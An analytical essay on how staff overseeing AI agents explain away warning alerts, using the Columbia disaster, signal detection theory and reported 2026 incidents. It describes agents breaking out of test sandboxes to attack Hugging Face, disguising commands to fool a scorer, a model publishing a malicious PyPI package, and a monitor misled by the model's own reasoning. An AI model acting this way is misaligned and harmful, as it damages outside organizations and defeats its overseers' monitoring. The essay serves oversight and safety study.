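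The engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted the result. They reasonably noted that the program ignored the tile's stronger lower layer. But they also relied on Crater having overestimated damage in tests with small pieces, and those tests were no guide to a piece 400 times as large. An overseer makes the same mistake by dismissing an alert about a new AI agent because the monitor used to overstate what older agents did.

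Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. When shuttles flew again in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off another part of the tank. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," the program's manager, Wayne Hale, said in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005).

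An AI company that marks anomalies as "does not fit" should distinguish having seen a behavior before from knowing why it happens. If an agent scans the network on ten nights and nothing breaks, staff have learned that it scans often, but not what it is looking for. They should compare the eleventh scan with what they expected before the first, not with the tenth.

Repetition should also trigger a review. NASA had a process for redoing a hazard analysis when it changed a design, but not when anomalies occurred. An AI company that rechecks its assumptions only when they expire or when the model changes would have the same gap. The company could decide in advance to refer the question to someone more senior after a third unexplained scan, and to keep it open until someone confirms the cause.

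### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expanded its use of software that reads agents' chains of thought and actions for signs of deception, data theft or sabotage. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging a concern. The most serious alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

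The rule moves the burden of proof, so that doubt is enough to pause a test. On June 27, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. In the example of the three alerts, an engineer with the correct likelihoods puts the probability of agent action at about 10% after the second alert. An engineer who needed a strong reason to stop would probably let the run continue, but one who had to show that the alert was false would pause it. The time limit also matters, because on July 19 responders didn't begin stopping the tests until about five and a half hours after the alert.

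The rule protects much less against a badly outdated picture. An engineer using the outdated likelihood would be almost certain of a network fault and might consider that conclusive. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "conclusively" means a high level of confidence or a cause that someone has found and checked. The rule would protect this engineer only if it required a checked cause, such as a log showing that the installer opened all 300 connections. Knowing that installers sometimes do this would not be enough.

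"False positive" is also ambiguous. If an agent triggers an alert by scanning a network during a hacking test, the alert is accurate, so a strict reader would pause the test. A more relaxed reader could call the alert false because scanning is normal in such tests. Under the second reading, overseers could dismiss an alert because they are used to seeing agents cheat, as they may have done before the breach.

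In August 2026, OpenAI was drafting severity triggers, a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. These triggers should help because they depend on what an agent has done, so staff don't first have to estimate what it might do next. But each behavior also needs a severity level, and someone who ranks notes between agents as minor is assuming that the notes can't lead to much, which could be an outdated belief.

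For training runs, OpenAI plans thresholds that separate problems needing immediate containment from those that staff can fix during training or before the next run. Fixing problems before the next run resembles NASA's rule for In-Flight Anomalies, and the practice could weaken in the same way if the next run is urgent.

The company also plans to decide who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Columbia's debris team shows why this matters, since it had suitable experts but no clear place in the chain of command. The right to approve a restart may be especially important, because commercial pressure is likely to be strongest then.

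In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answered a page. The commentator Alex Goryachev wrote in September that OpenAI had added automatic triggers to its monitoring of Astra, a newer model, to interrupt high-risk or misaligned behavior for a security review. An automatic stop keeps the run from continuing while someone forms a first explanation. People still have to choose the triggers beforehand and interpret the behavior afterward.

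### Alarm fatigue, form-filling and the cost of pauses

Staff who receive too many false alarms stop taking them seriously, and the DeepMind reviewers list this alert fatigue among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight. If a company monitored 10 million agent sessions a month and its software raised a false severe alert in one of every 100,000, staff would receive 100 false alerts a month, or more than three a day. To reduce that to one a week, the company would need a false alarm rate of about one in 2.3 million sessions.

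Paging staff only for the most severe alerts reduces their workload, but a real warning sign might be ranked too low to page anyone. A company should also measure how well its staff are coping. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose recording how often RobotCorp's alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, and whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they work through more changes.

People can also treat rules as paperwork. The Columbia Board said that shuttle managers and engineers followed "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". But fewer rules would not necessarily have helped, since Columbia's debris team suffered because nobody followed the procedure that would have given it a manager. The DeepMind reviewers warn that a safety case is useful only if people treat it as a way to understand risks, not as a document they have to produce.

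AI makes it easier to complete paperwork without thinking, because a model can fill in a form convincingly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers to defend their case without AI help and to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. A team can't spend four person-months on a review for every training run, but it can fill in three lines and ask the on-call engineer to explain them.

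Pauses take time and computing power, so they are easier to justify when a company can stop one run without stopping the rest. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. It has also accepted much longer pauses. In August, Mowshowitz quoted a report by the journalist Alex Heath that described a two-week pause in Astra's training and a larger run that was still on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

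That pause had the chief executive's public support and came after a widely reported breach. An engineer who stops an expensive run alone at night has less protection, especially if the alert turns out to be false. NASA's managers avoided a label that could have delayed a launch, and engineers may likewise avoid calling an alert unexplained if doing so delays the company's work by a week. Saving the run's progress before pausing would make the decision easier, but whether a pause is worthwhile still depends on the harm it might prevent.

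## How can one tell a justified benign explanation from a mistaken one?

Most alerts about AI systems may well be harmless, so an overseer who accepts a benign explanation will usually be right. A single closed alert therefore shows little about whether the overseer judged well or was lucky. A company learns more by testing each overseer on many alerts whose causes somebody else already knows.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts, one of which is a real warning sign. Its reviewers escalate 90% of real warning signs and 5% of harmless alerts. On average they escalate 0.9 real alerts and about 50 harmless ones, so under 2% of the escalated alerts are real, even though the reviewers are good at their job. If ten of the 1,000 alerts were real, about 15% of the escalated alerts would be real.

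The closed alerts look even more reassuring, because only about one in 9,500 of them is a real warning sign. An engineer could close alerts for years without hearing of a mistake. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because these reviewers are right about 95% of the time, while someone who closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every real warning sign.

### When a probably harmless alert justifies a pause

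A benign explanation can be by far the likeliest one and still be a bad reason to let a run continue. The company should pause when

probability of harm × cost of that harm > cost of the pause

where the cost of the harm includes only what a pause would prevent. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost time, and an agent's escape would cost $10 million. An alert that nobody has read yet has a 0.1% chance of being real, so the expected harm is $10,000 and pausing for every alert would cost more than it saved. An escalated alert has a 1.8% chance of being real. The expected harm is then about $177,000, so a pause is well worth the money, although more than 98% of such pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

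An outdated capability assumption distorts both the probability and the damage estimate on the left of the rule. In the example of the three alerts, using a year-old picture of the agent's capabilities cut the estimated chance that agent action would produce an alert to about a quarter of its true value. The same error here would cut the probability from 1.8% to about 0.4%. An engineer with that picture might also think an escaped agent could damage only a few internal machines, at a cost of $2 million.

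| Expected harm | Escape would cost $10 million (correct) | Escape would cost $2 million (outdated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% chance (correct) | $177,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.4% chance (outdated) | $43,000 | $8,600 |

Either mistake alone leaves the expected harm above $20,000, so the engineer would still pause. Making both brings it below $20,000, and they will often occur together because both follow from the belief that the agent is weak. An engineer who correctly identifies the agent as the cause can still make the second mistake, as OpenAI's responders may have done on June 27.

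Nobody knows these costs exactly, but the rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what cost a decision implies. If an engineer is 98% sure the cause is a network fault, and to save $20,000 lets the run continue, the engineer is implying that an escape would cost less than $1 million. Colleagues can dispute that figure even if they know nothing about package installers.

### Telling alerts apart and being willing to escalate them

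A company that misses too many warning signs may have reviewers who can't tell real alerts from harmless ones, or reviewers who can but are reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two problems.

Imagine that each alert gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Real warning signs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it represents the reviewer's ability to tell them apart. The reviewer escalates everything above a chosen level of suspicion, called the criterion or cutoff. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

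d′ = z(share of real alerts escalated) − z(share of harmless alerts escalated)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the reviewers who escalate 90% of real alerts and 5% of harmless ones, d′ is about 2.9. The table compares two ways of raising 90% to 99%.

| | d′ | Real alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated, out of 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 2.9 | 90% | 50 |
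| Same ability, lower cutoff | 2.9 | 99% | 274 |
| Better ability, same number of false alarms | 4.0 | 99% | 50 |

A stricter rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, lowers the cutoff and makes staff more willing to stop a run. It doesn't make them better at judging what they see unless they use the half hour to read the agent's log. To improve that judgment, measured by d′, a company has to give its reviewers better evidence or more current knowledge.

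An outdated picture can make real warning signs look less suspicious than harmless alerts, which is worse than lowering d′. The engineer with the badly outdated likelihood grew surer of a network fault with each alert, so a night with three alerts seemed less like the work of an agent than a night with one. If the company told this engineer to escalate more, the extra cases would mostly be harmless.

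The distinction also matters when a company checks whether it has improved. Staff who have just lived through a breach will escalate more, so they will miss less for a while even if they have learned nothing about agents. The company can tell whether they have learned anything only if it also counts false alarms.

### The case against over-reading AI behavior

Sometimes the benign explanation is justified because the alarming one never had much support. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on AI scheming was repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded impressive signs like this without working out how often they would occur by chance.

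The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, and he documented every exchange between Nim and the trainers. When he watched the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. The simpler explanation, that apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted, fit the data well.

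Summerfield and colleagues made four criticisms of the scheming research. Later incidents have answered some of them better than others.

| Criticism in 2025 | An example they gave | After the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is anecdotal | GPT-4 was said to have deceived a worker into solving an online puzzle, but a researcher had suggested the service and done the browsing | Largely answered for rule-breaking by agents |
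| Studies lack hypotheses and control conditions | A model told to give wrong answers did so, which may show only that models follow instructions | Partly answered |
| Nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming | A model torn between two instructions sounds sinister if one is to shut down, but not if both concern desserts | Stands |
| Researchers describe findings in human terms | Models "pretend" or "know" that they are in a test | Stands |

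The investigation of the Hugging Face attack goes well beyond anecdote, because Wijk and colleagues counted the agents involved and found about 700 attackers. The attack also weakens the complaint that researchers invent scenarios in which misbehavior is the obvious way to reach a goal, since OpenAI had not meant to give its agents impossible tasks and nobody had scripted the attack on a real company. An accidental internet connection can't excuse the model's behavior in the test by the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

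Even so, these agents were taking hacking tests with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The critics had asked for this sort of comparison, and its result is a reason not to assume that agents behave this way everywhere.

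The missing theory is still a problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised some commands, but apparently did so to fool an automated scorer and pass their test. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that was scheming, and counting more agents won't settle the question. An engineer on call doesn't need the answer, because a break-in calls for the same response whether or not it was scheming.

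Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument, which some researchers might make, that scheming is so dangerous that any kind of evidence for it should count. They object that judging evidence by how much the outcome matters leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right about what researchers should report. But the pause rule treats the probability of harm separately from its severity, so an overseer can write "probably harmless, 2% chance of an escape" and still stop the run. The analysts who exaggerated the threat from Iraq had conflated the two.

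### What Anthropic found in its own tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. Four of the six hit the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

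In each test, Claude had to break into a made-up organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic started the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. On this account, everyone missed the warning signs rather than explaining them away.

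The most worrying case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real computers installed it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because computer clocks gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic first gave a fairly reassuring explanation, judging the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure because Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. The main evidence for that belief was Claude's chain of thought. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed."

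Experiments changed Anthropic's view. Researchers added signs that the network was real, then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. Telling the model outright that it was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

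Taking the model's stated belief at face value made this incident sound less serious, although people usually worry that describing AI in human terms will make it sound more dangerous than it is. So the critics' rule against reading too much into a chain of thought applies to comforting explanations too. It also applies to the new explanation, because "biased reasoning" is a claim about what goes on inside the model, and Anthropic describes some of the evidence for it as weak.

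Anthropic responded seriously from the start, so its first account was not fully a benign explanation. It shut down the tests, contacted the victims and published what it knew within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure. But a reader could have concluded from that account that fixing the network would solve most of the problem.

The first search relied on AI agents to find relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set that turned out to have internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes OpenAI as saying its own wider review was still going on.

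### Planting alerts with known answers

Airports can measure how often screeners miss threats by using threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, then learns whether the weapon was real. Supervisors can then estimate each screener's detection rate without waiting for a real threat.

An AI company could do the same by changing the dates and names in logs from past incidents and mixing those logs with the night's alerts. It should plant harmless faults too, since it needs both kinds to calculate d′. For each alert, the reviewer would write down the likely cause and what they assumed the agent could do. If a reviewer opened a planted escape, wrote "installer fault, agent can't search a network" and closed it, the company would have a clearer example than any in the public incident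 records of someone explaining away a warning sign because of an outdated belief.

Planted alerts have limits:

- A small test is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted escapes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.
- The company can plant only what it has thought of. In April 2026, nobody would have planted a message board hidden in a package server.
- Staff who know about the tests gain a new benign explanation, "it's probably a drill."

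Automated monitors are easier to test because a company can run them on the same transcript repeatedly. OpenAI replayed a few situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the model's chain of thought and left its actions. The monitor had received a record of the attack but accepted the model's account that the targets were simulated. This is good evidence that an automated monitor can explain away a warning sign, although the benign explanation came from the model rather than from an outdated picture of what models can do.

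Hiding the chain of thought from the monitor would not always help. In another of the incidents, a research model recognized in its chain of thought that it had harmed a real system, and Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed the attack without that text. A company could run the monitor with and without the chain of thought and have a person review any case where the verdicts differ.

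### Rereading closed alerts and scoring predictions

A company can also give closed alerts to a second reviewer who sees the raw evidence but not the first reviewer's explanation. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this might make a large difference. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's commands, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence as real in only 1% of cases.

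That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had often not addressed the matter. A reader who called everything real would also do well on this test, so the test also needs some simulated results. Context can be useful too, since a second reviewer who doesn't know that an installer was broken that night may see an attack where there was none.

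Rereading closed alerts at random would take far too long. In the example with 1,000 alerts, only one closed alert in about 9,500 was a real warning sign. If a second reviewer checked 300 closed alerts and found no mistakes, the company could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%. The company would do better to reread alerts that reviewers closed without opening the agent's log, and to add some planted alerts.

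One can also score the predictions that overseers write down before a run. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An engineer who gave a 1% chance that the agent was responsible scores 0.98 if it was, while one who gave a 30% chance scores 0.49.

The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of forecasts, works badly for rare events. Over 1,000 alerts with one real warning sign, an engineer who always answers 0% scores 0.001, almost the same as one who always gives the correct base rate. A logarithmic score avoids this by infinitely penalizing anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. A company can also ask engineers to forecast more common events, such as whether a new model will manage to search a practice network.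 The answer arrives within days and tests the capability assumption directly.

### Hindsight and OpenAI's claim about its monitoring

All these measurements depend on someone deciding afterward what a reviewer should have noticed, and people who know the outcome are bad at this. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won gave it 57%.

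Participants were largely unaware of the effect, which appeared even when the reported outcome was false. In further experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known without being told and what others had known.

Anyone who reads about the Hugging Face breach is in the same position. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs," and Fortune concluded that its monitoring had been inadequate. Both may be right, but both were judging alerts they already knew to be important. To judge the on-call staff's advice of June 27 fairly, a reader would also need to know how many other alerts that month looked just as serious, but OpenAI's report concentrates on the alerts that turned out to matter.

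A company can also look better in hindsight than it should. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. They reached the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 a.m. on July 11, so the monitor could have taken about two days to raise an alert and still met the claim.

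But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done. It says that it had improved its ability to find such behavior in old transcripts "with the benefit of hindsight." That remark is about its retrospective reviews, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the live monitor uses the same improvements. If it does, OpenAI has tested the monitor on a case that helped shape it. OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that alerted someone about every run would also have caught this attack.

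Even a page on July 9 might not have stopped the attack. The June 27 alert reached the right people, and they let the test continue. So the claim is mainly about seeing a warning sign. The response would have depended on how staff interpreted the sign and whether OpenAI's new rule for pausing was in force.

A fairer test would leave the monitor unchanged and run it on incidents that its builders had never studied, mixed with thousands of ordinary runs. Other companies' incidents would work well. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so OpenAI could start with it if its engineers haven't already used it to improve their monitor.
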